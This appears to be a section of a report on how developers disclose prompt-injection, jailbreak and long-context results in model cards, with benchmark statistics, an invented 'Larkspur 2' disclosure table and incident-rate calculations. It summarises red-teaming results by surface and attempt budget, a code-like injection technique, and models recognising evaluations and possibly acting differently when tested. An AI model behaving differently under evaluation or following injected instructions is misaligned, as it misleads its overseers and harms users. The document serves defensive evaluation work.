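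The results support reporting scores at more than one length. When the range grew from 128,000 to a million tokens, 20 of the 26 models changed rank, and seven moved by at least two places. GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth as its combined score dropped from 73.7 to 58.2. Its retrieval score fell from 88.2 to 47.3, but its score for learning a classification task from examples in the input was still 98.0. A single long-context score would have hidden that difference. Some inputs may also have exceeded GPT-5.2's context window and had their middle removed, which could account for part of its fall.

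*ATLAS* also attaches a margin of error to each combined score, usually one to two points. The researchers estimate the variation among items and carry that uncertainty through to the final score. Where several questions share one long text, they treat them as a group, because a model that misreads the text may get all of them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 77.8 to 77.1 on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, but each score has a margin of about 1.5 points, so the order could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's loss of 15 points is too large to be due to chance.

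The full test uses about 1.7 billion input tokens per model, roughly 45% of them in the million-token slice. At an illustrative $5 per million tokens, the input costs about $8,600. A version limited to 128,000 tokens costs about a seventh as much and ranks the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement). The shorter version is good enough for a quick check during development, but it can't reveal a collapse at 256,000 tokens. GLM-4.7's score, for example, fell from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000.

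### Effective context length

A curve is the fuller record, but deployers often want a single number for the longest input they can safely send. The effective context length provides one if the tester states the standard behind it. Let τ be the fraction of the short-input score that a model has to keep. The effective context length is then the largest tested length L at which the score, both there and at every shorter length tested, stays above τ times the short-input score:

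S(L′) > τ × S(shortest length), for every tested length L′ up to L

Suppose a model produces this invented curve:

| Input length | Score | Share of the 8K score |
|---|---|---|
| 8K | 92% | 100% |
| 32K | 90% | 98% |
| 128K | 84% | 91% |
| 256K | 71% | 77% |
| 1M | 55% | 60% |

With τ = 0.9, the score has to stay above 0.9 × 92 = 82.8%. The model passes at 128K and fails at 256K, so its effective context length is 128K. With τ = 0.75, the score only has to stay above 69%, and the effective context length is 256K. A developer who chose the lower τ without stating it could double the advertised context length.

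The condition about shorter lengths matters because some models' scores fall and then rise again as inputs get longer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.8% in the MRCR slice from 128,000 to 256,000 tokens and 18.5% in the much longer slice up to about a million. If a model passes at 1 million tokens but fails at 256,000, a deployer can't rely on it for every input below 1 million.

Effective context length also depends on the task. With τ = 0.85 and the score at 4,000 tokens as the baseline, the published figures for Qwen2.5-7B give an effective context length of 32,000 tokens on question answering and 8,000 on NoLiMa. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, they give 32,000 and 4,000. A length measured on a lookup test is therefore likely to be too high for harder work.

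A relative standard can also make a weak model look good. A model that scores 40% at every length has an effective context length of 1M for any τ below 1, although it is wrong most of the time. *RULER* used a fixed threshold of 85.6%, the score of the small model Llama2-7B at 4,000 tokens. On the invented curve, that threshold gives an effective context length of 32K. A fixed threshold makes models easier to compare, but the resulting length depends on general ability as well as resistance to length. Stating the short-input score next to the effective length lets a reader judge both.

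Sampling error can easily change the answer. With n independent items and a score of p, the 95% margin is about:

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 100 items and a score of 59%, this margin is about ±10 points. Most tasks in *ATLAS* have about 100 items at each length, so the score for one task at one length is far less certain than the combined score. On the invented curve, the 84% at 128K has a margin of about ±7 points with 100 items and is only 1.2 points above the bar for τ = 0.9. If these were the true scores and the tester repeated the experiment with new items, 128K would pass only about 60% of the time. Even if the bar were known exactly, the tester would need about 3,600 items at 128K to distinguish 84% from 82.8%. Reporting the effective context length as "32K to 128K" usually takes less testing and lets the deployer choose the cautious end.

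### Whether synthetic tests predict practical use

Synthetic tests give testers control that real documents don't. A program can produce new items after a model's training has ended, put the evidence anywhere, extend the input to a million tokens and check the answers automatically. Critics object that an artificial task is a poor proxy for real work, and *One Thousand and One Pairs* makes this objection about planted facts. *ATLAS* offers support for both sides.

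Huang and colleagues compared each model's average on three synthetic abilities (retrieval, aggregation and reasoning) with its average on four closer to applications (question answering, learning from examples, code and memory). For inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, the two averages shared 61% of their variance across the 26 models. For inputs of up to a million tokens, they shared 73%. Models that do well on the synthetic tests therefore tend to do well on the others.

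But 15 models differed by at least four places between the two rankings for inputs up to 128,000 tokens, and one differed by 12. Qwen3.6-Plus came first on retrieval and 22nd on code. Across all 26 models, retrieval and code scores had a rank correlation of only 0.07, so choosing a coding model by its MRCR score would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

The overall correlation also comes largely from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the ten models with the highest combined scores up to 128,000 tokens, the correlation between the synthetic and application averages in the published table is about −0.2. Ten models are too few to establish a negative relationship, and selecting models by a combined score tends to weaken or reverse the correlation between its parts. Still, a deployer who has narrowed the choice to leading models can't rely on synthetic scores to choose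 among them.

A model with a low synthetic score can also still do well on application tasks. Kimi-K2.6 scored only 35.6 on retrieval, which *ATLAS* measures with the eight-copy version of MRCR, but it ranked sixth on the application tasks. It did well at code and at learning from examples, which don't depend much on finding the fourth of eight similar poems. Failure to find a single planted fact would be a more serious warning.

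The application scores in *ATLAS* do not measure practical use directly either. In its question-answering task, the model identifies relevant passages in a large collection, which is close to retrieval. Language models wrote the conversations in its memory test, which may make the test easier for similar models. The 61% therefore measures how well one group of benchmarks predicts another. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to compare benchmark scores with the errors that customers encounter in deployed products, and *ATLAS* has no such data.

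A developer can use a synthetic test with fixed questions to find the input length at which performance starts to fall and which operation fails first, but this can't replace a test on material like the deployer's own. For a product that answers questions about building permits, 200 real permit files with checked answers would be better evidence than another synthetic test with a planted fact, even if the files reached only 60,000 tokens.

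## What published model cards report

OpenAI published four safety documents for its GPT-6 models in 2026: *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September; *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* on 7 October; *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October; and *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November. The Astra card has separate headings for fixed jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. The Terra addendum has one heading for jailbreaks and one for prompt injection, so a deployer who wants to compare multi-turn results has to check whether the addendum still reports them.

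Anthropic (2026) summarises its system cards on its Transparency Hub, a website for readers who don't want to read a 200-page document. It released its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and made it available to developers, companies and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Carbon may already have a successor, since PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* also mentions a Gemini 4 Neon.

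OpenAI's June 2026 card for GPT-5.6 gives prompt-injection results for at least two surfaces, according to the security company NeuralTrust, so press claims from that spring that OpenAI reported only one are out of date. Sol, the flagship model, scored 1.000 with connectors, which link a model to outside services, and 0.910 when calling functions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that by 5 August OpenAI had added results to the card showing that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than attacks typed into the chat. Press reports in spring 2026 also claimed that Google had moved the subject of prompt injection out of its model cards into a separate document.

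The claim about Google is unconfirmed. Google reported Carbon's injection result in the launch post, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't show what Google's model cards leave out.

### Nine fields compared

The table marks a field as reported if the developer gives a result or a section on it, and as partly reported if an important condition or the number is missing. A field marked "not found" may still be reported in the full card, because the card's summary, its list of contents and press accounts can omit results. All dates are in 2026.

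| Field | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main documents | Opus 5.5 card (22 September); Haiku 5.5 summary (October) | GPT-6 Astra card (3 September); GPT-6.2 card (17 November) | Gemini 4 Carbon launch post (28 October) |
| Jailbreaks | Partly reported: none of critical severity found (Opus 5.5) | Reported: fixed and multi-turn (Astra) | Not found |
| Indirect prompt injection | Reported (Haiku 5.5) | Partly reported: section on prompt injection (Astra) | Partly reported: a single figure |
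| Surfaces | Reported: coding, tool use, computer use (Haiku 5.5) | Partly reported: two surfaces (GPT-5.6 card, June) | Not found |
| Attempt budget | Reported: 1, 10 and 15 attempts (Haiku 5.5) | Not found | Not found |
| Adaptive attacks | Partly reported: attacker trained on earlier models (Haiku 5.5) | Partly reported: multi-turn jailbreaks (Astra) | Not found |
| Results without safeguards | Reported (Haiku 5.5) | Not found | Not found |
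| Long-context scores by length slice | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Safety at length | Partly reported: conversations, without token counts (Haiku 5.5) | Partly reported: a claim without a figure (Astra overview) | Not found |
| Outside testers | Reported (Opus 5.5) | Reported (Astra, GPT-6.2) | Partly reported: takes part in a US government process |

This comparison doesn't include Meta, xAI or the developers of open-weight models. The attack results for Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.5 came from Anthropic's card for Opus 5 and from FAR.AI. Those results help a deployer choose a model, but they can't show what Meta or xAI disclosed.

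### What the attack results leave out

Anthropic gives the most usable injection results of the three. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. The rate was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. Anthropic recommends the model for browser use, which can involve reading and clicking on a screen, so a deployer who saw only the 7.1% figure would underestimate the risk of screen use by a factor of more than three.

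An overall rate also depends on how many scenarios come from each surface. If each surface had equal weight, Haiku's overall rate would be 9.5%, or 2.1% without the computer-use scenarios. Anthropic's chart compares its models with several from other developers, but three of the other developers' models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were not tested on computer use, so their overall rates can't be compared with Haiku's.

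Anthropic also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on earlier Claude models. It made 200 attempts in each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios, and fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5. That means at most ten attempts succeeded, but the summary doesn't show whether they were in one scenario or several. Against Haiku 4.5, 58% of attempts succeeded in coding and 19% in computer use. As in the Opus 5 test, the attacker may have trained on the older model, which would exaggerate the improvement.

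Anthropic is vaguer about jailbreaks. In the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 card, it states that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" in its tests of cyber safeguards, and it makes the same statement about Fable 5.1. This doesn't tell readers how many less severe jailbreaks testers found or how hard they looked. For both models, Anthropic set its filters to block more than necessary while it works on reducing false alarms, so some of the protection comes from settings that also block harmless requests.

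OpenAI's Astra card covers robustness in four pages (13 to 16) and whether monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning in about 27. The difference may reflect what OpenAI considers most dangerous in its strongest model, but the robustness pages matter more to someone building an email assistant.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol, the next model in the family, resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 287 times as often, at 2.87% against 0.01%. Cross writes for a little-known news site, so these figures are worth checking against OpenAI's October update before anyone relies on them. They come without an attempt budget, so they can't be compared with the 1.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5 within 15 attempts.

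It is also unclear how much of Sol's resistance comes from the model itself. NeuralTrust argues that, since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's case for safety has relied more on the systems around the model, which run on OpenAI's servers, and that companies building agents need equivalent controls of their own. NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Results for the model without those systems would let deployers test the argument.

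Google reports an attack success rate of 0.0% for Gemini 4 Carbon on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026), a listing in a software directory. Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*, a Romanian news report, notes that this doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. Neither account gives the number of attempts, the surfaces tested or the benchmark's version. If Google used the 28-scenario version that Anthropic ran on Opus 5, the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 10%.

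It is also unclear from the accounts of the injection result whether filters were on, so a deployer can't tell whether Carbon ignored the attacks or a filter removed them first. By contrast, Google ran Carbon's three cybersecurity capability tests without guardrails and said so, which is good practice.

### What outside testers tested

All three developers mention outside testers, but few of those testers examined the failures that concern most deployers. The Astra card lists contributions from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, under alignment and monitorability. For GPT-6.2, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Sequitur Research and SecureBio on biological risks, and UK AISI and the security company Irregular on cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR as pre-release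 evaluators. A card can therefore name many respected testers without including an independent test of prompt injection or long inputs.

Outsiders can also contribute a test without running it. Gray Swan, UK AISI and a US government centre created the injection benchmark in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 summary. Using an outside test makes it harder for a developer to pick easy attacks, but the developer can still make other choices, such as which reasoning setting to use or which result to put in the summary.

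Outside tests are most valuable when they disagree with the developer's own. OpenAI's biological tests showed little progress from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. On cyberattacks, UK AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier, while Irregular saw no improvement over its predecessor. The testers used different tasks, so each may be right about the tasks it used. If the card had included only one of these results, readers would not have known that the testers disagreed.

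### A long-context test that disappeared

No developer in the comparison has published recent scores for separate ranges of input length. Anthropic used to publish them, and its model cards from February to July 2026 show how such scores can disappear from a developer's reporting.

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one item among near copies, with inputs of up to about a million tokens. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 32.2% in April, closer to the 18.5% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored on the longest inputs. Different reasoning settings probably don't explain the drop, because changing them had moved Opus 4.6's score by only about two points.

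To its credit, Anthropic published the drop. It argued that MRCR stacks distractors unrealistically and that GraphWalks, which requires a model to follow links through a long list, is a better test. But the long-context section of the July card for Opus 5 gives no results for either benchmark. Its only result is for ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, with no breakdown by input length.

Anthropic's shorter documents for Opus 5.5 give no long-context score. The Transparency Hub refers readers to Section 8 of the card for capabilities. The launch post instead gives an example in which a tester completed a migration of 680,000 lines of code in less than a day. At ten tokens a line, that is about 6.8 million tokens, far more than a million-token window can hold, so the model must have worked through the code in parts, with tools to search and edit it. The example is evidence that an agent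 can manage a large project, but a deployer can't infer from it how well the model reads one very long input.

There is a good case for Anthropic's change of test. Few customers need a model to find the fourth of eight similar poems, which is the kind of retrieval MRCR tests, and MRCR scores had almost no relation to coding scores in the *ATLAS* results. If Anthropic had traded some skill at MRCR for better work on real code, most of its customers would benefit. Developers also increasingly sell their models for work that lasts hours or days. NDTV Profit describes Fable 5.2 as a model for such work, and Google advertises Carbon's "long horizon capabilities". For these uses, testing a model on a whole programming task may be more informative than testing retrieval from a text that no agent would load all at once.

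The argument from realism has weaknesses, though. GraphWalks is also unrealistic, since nobody sends an assistant arrows between random codes, while near copies are common in ordinary archives. MRCR was just as artificial in February, when Anthropic published a score of 78.3% on it.

ProgramBench doesn't isolate the effect of context length, because its single score mixes any loss from length with failures of planning, tool use and knowledge. A model that programs well could get a high score in July even if recall at 800,000 tokens had not improved since April. Someone with a 700,000-token case file therefore can't tell from the Opus 5 card whether the problem with Opus 4.7 was fixed.

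The record partly supports both readings. Anthropic had a plausible reason to stop treating MRCR as its main test, and there is no evidence that it dropped the test to hide another bad score. But it also dropped its preferred replacement from the long-context section, and MRCR's faults don't easily explain that. Neither does cost, since 100 inputs of a million tokens each cost about $800 at Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens. Whatever the motive, deployers lost the comparison just after learning something important from it.

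### Other losses that developers disclosed

OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.2 card that the Instant version resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. It attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to weaker refusals in some cases involving illicit activity, which it promised to investigate. This explanation helps deployers more than the score alone because it identifies the kind of request they need to retest.

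The disclosure for GPT-6.2 is harder to use. OpenAI said it had "adjusted both models' refusal boundaries" for high-risk requests after seeing regressions in jailbreak resistance. thezvi welcomes the plain statement and considers the problem partly mitigated. A deployer in security or biology also needs to know how many legitimate requests the adjusted models refuse.

The Opus 5.5 model card reports the model's weaker results in the executive summary, where readers are likely to see them. Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate and helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate. In Claude Code, it refused 81.0% of harmful requests, compared with 89.0% for Opus 5, a difference of about five requests in a set of 61. A security firm might still prefer Opus 5.5, but the operator of a public coding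 service has more reason to worry about the lower refusal rate.

Launch posts tend to omit qualifications that appear in model cards. The Opus 5.5 card reports that the model performed "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes, but it also describes an exception in which the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. The launch post's list of improvements describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection and leaves out the exception.

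### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

Outsiders can't reproduce some of the results in the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a problem the research organisation Simula raised in an analysis of the card. A deployer who doubts one of those results can't repeat the test to check it.

Customers often can't obtain the model that a card's results describe. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted people and organisations can use directly, while ordinary customers get Fable 5.1. If a customer repeats the biology or cybersecurity tests and gets a safer result, that may only show that Fable's stricter filters work.

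Outside testers with special access can also end up testing a different version from the one released. In a review of the 5.2 card, thezvi notes that METR had tested an early version of the underlying model, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing a stronger version is the cautious choice when measuring dangerous capabilities. But an early version could be more or less resistant to prompt injection than the final one, so its results would be a poor guide to the released model.

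A model card may also report results on a modified version of a public benchmark. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used StrongReject, a public set of forbidden requests, but removed those that all its models had consistently handled safely. Suppose a model handles 285 of 300 requests safely, for a score of 95%. If the developer removes 150 requests that every model passed, the same model scores 135 out of 150, or 90%. OpenAI used the harder version because it separates strong models better. But an outsider who runs the original version will get a higher score and may wrongly conclude that the model has improved. The remaining requests also depend on which models the developer used to select them.

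Some results may not carry over to ordinary use, even when the test is repeated exactly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. A model that recognises a jailbreak test might refuse more often than it would with a real user. thezvi suspects that a similar effect lowered the model's scores on biological tasks. The concern is greatest for artificial tests, because prompts made of random codes or invented poems look little like customers' requests.

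Developers have begun to offer outsiders closer access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Such assessors could check an injection result without the developer having to publish the attacks. The announced scope doesn't mention accuracy on long inputs, so they might still not examine a case like Opus 4.7's.

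### What surveys of documentation can see

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, a December 2025 survey, Mamirov and colleagues counted how often model cards contained each kind of section. Surveys like this cover many more documents than anyone could check by hand, and they show whether developers mention evaluation or limitations at all, but they can't separate a good injection test from a bad one. A card whose safety evaluation section merely calls the model "robust" is counted the same as one that reports results for three surfaces and three attempt budgets.

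The Foundation Model Transparency Index, started by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies against 100 indicators. Because it scores companies rather than model cards, a developer like Google gets credit for a result it publishes in a launch post. But a deployer may never find that result, and a company can satisfy an indicator about disclosing evaluations with a weak evaluation.

Both methods also cover only one point in time. A survey of Anthropic's cards in February 2026 would have found long-context scores broken down by length, while one in July would have found a long-context section containing a result. A survey that recorded only whether the section existed would have marked the two cards the same.

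## Writing and reading the robustness section of a card

People repeat the numbers in model cards without the conditions behind them. The Decoder based its headline about a solved security problem on a zero that Claude Opus 5 reached only with added safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a passage from the same card, in which GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to fall to an attacker with 15 attempts. The card's warning that the rival models may have had safeguards switched on is in a different paragraph, and the quoted passage doesn't include it. Card authors can make such omissions less likely by putting each condition right next to its number.

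### A procedure for the author

The card's author first lists the failure classes that matter for the model and marks each one as tested, partly tested or untested. Without this list, readers tend to assume that a good result covers more than it does. For example, a deployer whose product reads photographs may take a low success rate for prompt injection as evidence about images, even though the tester used only text.

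The section should next state the model version, settings and safeguards for each result. One line at the top isn't enough, because the same setting can lower the attack success rate in one test and raise it in another. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports that extended thinking cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Averaging over settings can also make results hard to compare. In a test of harmful computer-use requests, Opus 5 refused 93.75% and Mythos 5 refused 85.71%, but the Opus 5 figure averages runs with and without thinking, while the Mythos 5 figure comes only from runs with thinking.

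Reasoning mode halved the success rate of Cisco's multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, but it was off by default. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), none of the public benchmarks and model cards that Cisco's researchers reviewed showed such an effect. A deployer who kept the default could therefore have run the more vulnerable configuration without knowing it.

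For each attack result, a card should report the attack surface, the unit counted, the number of attempts allowed, the sample size, the uncertainty interval, and whether the attacker adapted to the model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts, but that at least one attack usually succeeded within 200 attempts when the model operated a desktop. Reporting only one of these results would mislead readers who plan to use the model in the other setting.

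The interval keeps readers from ranking scores by differences that may be noise. Anthropic's injection tables bold the best score and underline the second best, with a note that this ignores the margin of error. In one row, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic switched its scanner on. Anthropic helpfully points out that the rise came from a single extra success in 2,800 attempts. It does publish margins elsewhere, such as the standard error of 3.5 to 5 points for a science benchmark in its launch post for Opus 5.5.

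For long inputs, the author reports scores on the same questions at several lengths, including one near the advertised limit, so that readers don't assume the model works well across its whole context window. An effective context length is also useful if the author states the standard used to determine it.

#### Regressions and retired tests

A regression is a result that got worse since the previous version of the model. The developer should list every regression and mark those that may be due to chance. To find them, the developer has to rerun the old model on the current test, because tests change between cards. Anthropic notes that some older models' results in the Opus 5 card differ from those in earlier cards for this reason. A reader who compared two cards directly might mistake an easier test for a better model.

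Some developers already report regressions plainly. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic said the model resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor but was "modestly weaker" in other ways, such as its tendency to give overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled substances. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones, both of which a security company would want to know before upgrading.

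According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco wants developers to publish success rates for each attack strategy and to hold a release for review if the model gets more than three percentage points worse against the techniques that succeed most often. That threshold requires a large test. If attacks succeed 20% of the time against both the old and the new model, and the developer tests each with 200 separate requests, chance alone will produce an apparent rise of more than three points in the success rate about 23% of the time.

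When a developer replaces a test, it should report the old one alongside the new one for one more release. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or the test. All Things How could report the collapse of Opus 4.7's MRCR score because Anthropic had run that test again while phasing it out. When Anthropic replaced the saturated Agent Red Teaming benchmark, readers who had followed the old scores couldn't compare them with the new ones. Reporting both tests for one release takes little extra work, since the developer already has the old test and the software to run it.

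#### Advice for each gap

Finally, the author states what a deployer should do about each weakness. In the card for Fable 5, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the model responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and says that updates to the system prompt on claude.ai largely fixed them. A deployer who calls the model through the API doesn't get that prompt, so the most useful entry for them would be the text of the updates, with the model's scores before and after.

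### One entry, written twice

Larkspur 2 is an invented model. A developer in a hurry might describe its robustness like this:

> Larkspur 2 is highly resistant to prompt injection and performs strongly across its full one-million-token context window.

No test result could contradict this sentence, and a deployer couldn't base a decision on it. The table gives the same developer's results in a form a deployer can use. All the numbers are invented, and the intervals are 95% intervals.

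| Field | Entry for Larkspur 2 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Snapshot of 4 May; tests from 11 to 20 May |
| Settings | Reasoning on, up to 32,000 tokens; email and web search tools; standard system instructions |
| Tested | Indirect prompt injection through email and web pages; questions about long contracts |
| Untested | Jailbreaks; images; computation-wasting inputs; languages other than English; injection in inputs above 30,000 tokens |
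| Attacker | Automated and adaptive, trained against Larkspur 2; 20 attempts in each of 120 scenarios |
| Injection without safeguards | 36 of 2,400 attempts succeeded (1.5%); attackers broke 18 of 120 scenarios (15%, interval 10% to 22%) |
| Injection with the scanner | 6 of 2,400 attempts succeeded (0.25%); attackers broke 4 of 120 scenarios (3%, interval 1% to 8%) |
| Where attacks worked | 14 of the 18 broken scenarios involved forwarding an email |
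| False alarms | The scanner blocked 4 of 500 harmless emails (0.8%, interval 0.3% to 2%) |
| Accuracy by length, same 200 questions | 8K: 93% (89% to 96%); 64K: 90% (85% to 93%); 256K: 79% (73% to 84%); 800K: 61% (54% to 67%) |
| Effective context length | 64K, if the model must keep 90% of its 8K score |
| Better than Larkspur 1 | Attackers broke 31 of the same 120 scenarios against Larkspur 1 without safeguards |
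| Worse than Larkspur 1 | Larkspur 1 scored 70% at 800K, so accuracy fell by 9 points (interval 3 to 15) |
| Retired test | Finding one planted fact at 800K: 99% for both versions. The contract questions replace this test from the next release |
| What to do | API customers: switch the scanner on, since it is off by default. Require a person's approval before the agent forwards mail. Above 64K, search for the relevant pages first. Before moving from Larkspur 1 with inputs near 800K, compare both versions on your own files |

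The developer could defend the vague sentence by citing the 1.5% and 99% figures, which are both accurate. But a law firm that relied on that sentence would send the model whole case files and get about four wrong answers in ten. The table fits on one page, and most of its rows take a few minutes to write once the tests are done.

Developers are most likely to leave out the row on forwarded emails because it describes a weakness precisely. But deployers can use that row to fix the problem with little effort, by removing the product's ability to forward mail. This avoids most of the scenarios in which attacks worked, and the product's owner might reasonably decide that it doesn't need the approval step.

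### From a success rate to expected incidents

A deployer can combine a card's success rate with an estimate of how many attacks the product will meet:

expected successes = pages read × share of pages with an attack × success rate per attempt

Suppose an agent reads 50,000 outside pages a month, and 1 in 10,000 of them carries an attack. Both numbers are assumptions. The agent then meets five attacks a month. In Anthropic's coding test, with extended thinking and no added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.56% of the time against Opus 5 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8:

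Opus 5: 5 × 0.0056 = 0.028 successes a month

Opus 4.8: 5 × 0.0703 = 0.35 successes a month

The deployer would expect one successful attack about every three years with Opus 5 and one about every three months with Opus 4.8. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack within a year is about 29% with Opus 5 and 99% with Opus 4.8.

These figures apply only if the agent's work resembles the coding test. If the agent browses the web, the browser rates of 3.70% and 31.5% apply, which give about 0.19 and 1.6 successes a month.

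The share of pages with an attack is the least reliable number in the calculation, because a card can't supply it. It could be far below 1 in 10,000 for an agent that reads government statistics, and far above it for one that reads job applications. Attacks also come in groups. If one attacker puts the same text on many pages, the agent may resist every copy or obey every copy. The expected number of successes stays the same, but a deployer could go two years without a leak and then have 20 in a day.

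#### Rates that are too high or too low

Anthropic calls the threat model in its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive", so the measured rates are probably higher than most real attackers would achieve. In the browser test, Anthropic also chose environments in which the model always sees the attack. On a real page, an agent may find what it needs and leave before it reaches the hidden text.

Other features make the rates too low. For example, the coding attacker had not practiced against Opus 5 itself. In previous cards, Anthropic included results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked its newest model directly, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card. New techniques also appear after a test is finished. In iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers now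 use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A scenario set built before that technique spread would probably not test for it.

A deployer usually can't tell which errors are larger, so it is safer to ask how wrong the rate would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a successful attack costs £20,000, and having a person approve the agent's actions costs £1,000 a month and would stop every attack. With five attempted attacks a month, the expected monthly loss without approval is £560 for Opus 5 and £7,030 for Opus 4.8. Approval is worth paying for with Opus 4.8 unless the measured rate is more than seven times too high. With Opus 5, it isn't worth paying for at the measured rate, but would be if the true rate were twice as high. A benchmark rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so the deployer needs its own test.

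The company also needs a test if its product has tools, languages or input lengths that the card lists as untested, or if a single successful attack would do damage that the company couldn't repair. The test should use the product's real instructions and tools. Even a small test is informative, but if no attack succeeds in 60 scenarios, the true share of breakable scenarios could still be up to about 5%.

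### Proposed formats

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short, standard summary of a model's test results for developers to show wherever people find the model, such as a download page or an API dashboard. Each card has five parts. Two list the languages and the kinds of input and output that the developer tested, because a developer can claim to "support" a language without testing it. Two more report capability and safety results, with the benchmark, metric and prompting method for each score. The last is for footnotes.

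The researchers filled in cards for three models to see how hard this would be. Even for OLMo 2, an unusually well documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, they had to look up metrics in other papers. The developer had reported safety only as an average over six datasets, so the card gives a single score, 80.6, for all kinds of safety failure. The format also calls for a common baseline, the score without worked examples in the prompt, but this was missing for six of the nine capability benchmarks. Developers have to supply the missing results when a template reveals gaps like these.

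The EvalCard template is too short for a robustness section. It has no fields for the attempt budget, the interval or the input length, so an author would have to put them in footnotes, where readers are likely to miss them. The researchers also haven't tested whether the cards help their intended readers.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, propose Fairness Cards, which record how someone tested a generative model for bias. They justify each field by the mistake it exposes. In one experiment, they gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B four kinds of prompt and counted stereotyped words in what it wrote about people of different sexes and religions. The rate exceeded 5% for every group when the model continued stories, but for no group when it wrote personnel memos. An auditor who used only one kind of prompt could therefore have reported that every group exceeded 5%, or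 that none did. The same could happen with attacks, since a tester also chooses which ones to include.

Deployers can use a Prompt Card to document the instructions, data and examples that their product puts into the model's input. In *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026) adapted this format from the model card. In one of their cards, for a program that turns football statistics into scouting reports, they warn that the program isn't fit for professional scouting.

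| Format | What it records well | What a robustness section needs in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Model card, as first proposed | Results for separate conditions and their combinations | The attacker and the attempt budget |
| EvalCard | Metric and prompting method for each score; languages tested | Attempt budget, intervals and input lengths |
| Fairness Card | Prompts, sample sizes, intervals, refusals and the product's safety layers | A description of the attacker, since the format was designed for bias |
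| Prompt Card | A product's own instructions, data and examples | Attack results for the finished product |

A developer could combine these formats by putting the Larkspur table in the full card and an EvalCard on the download page, with the attempt budget and interval added to each of the EvalCard's safety scores. Most deployers will see only the EvalCard, so it should include the regressions too.

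### Why results expire

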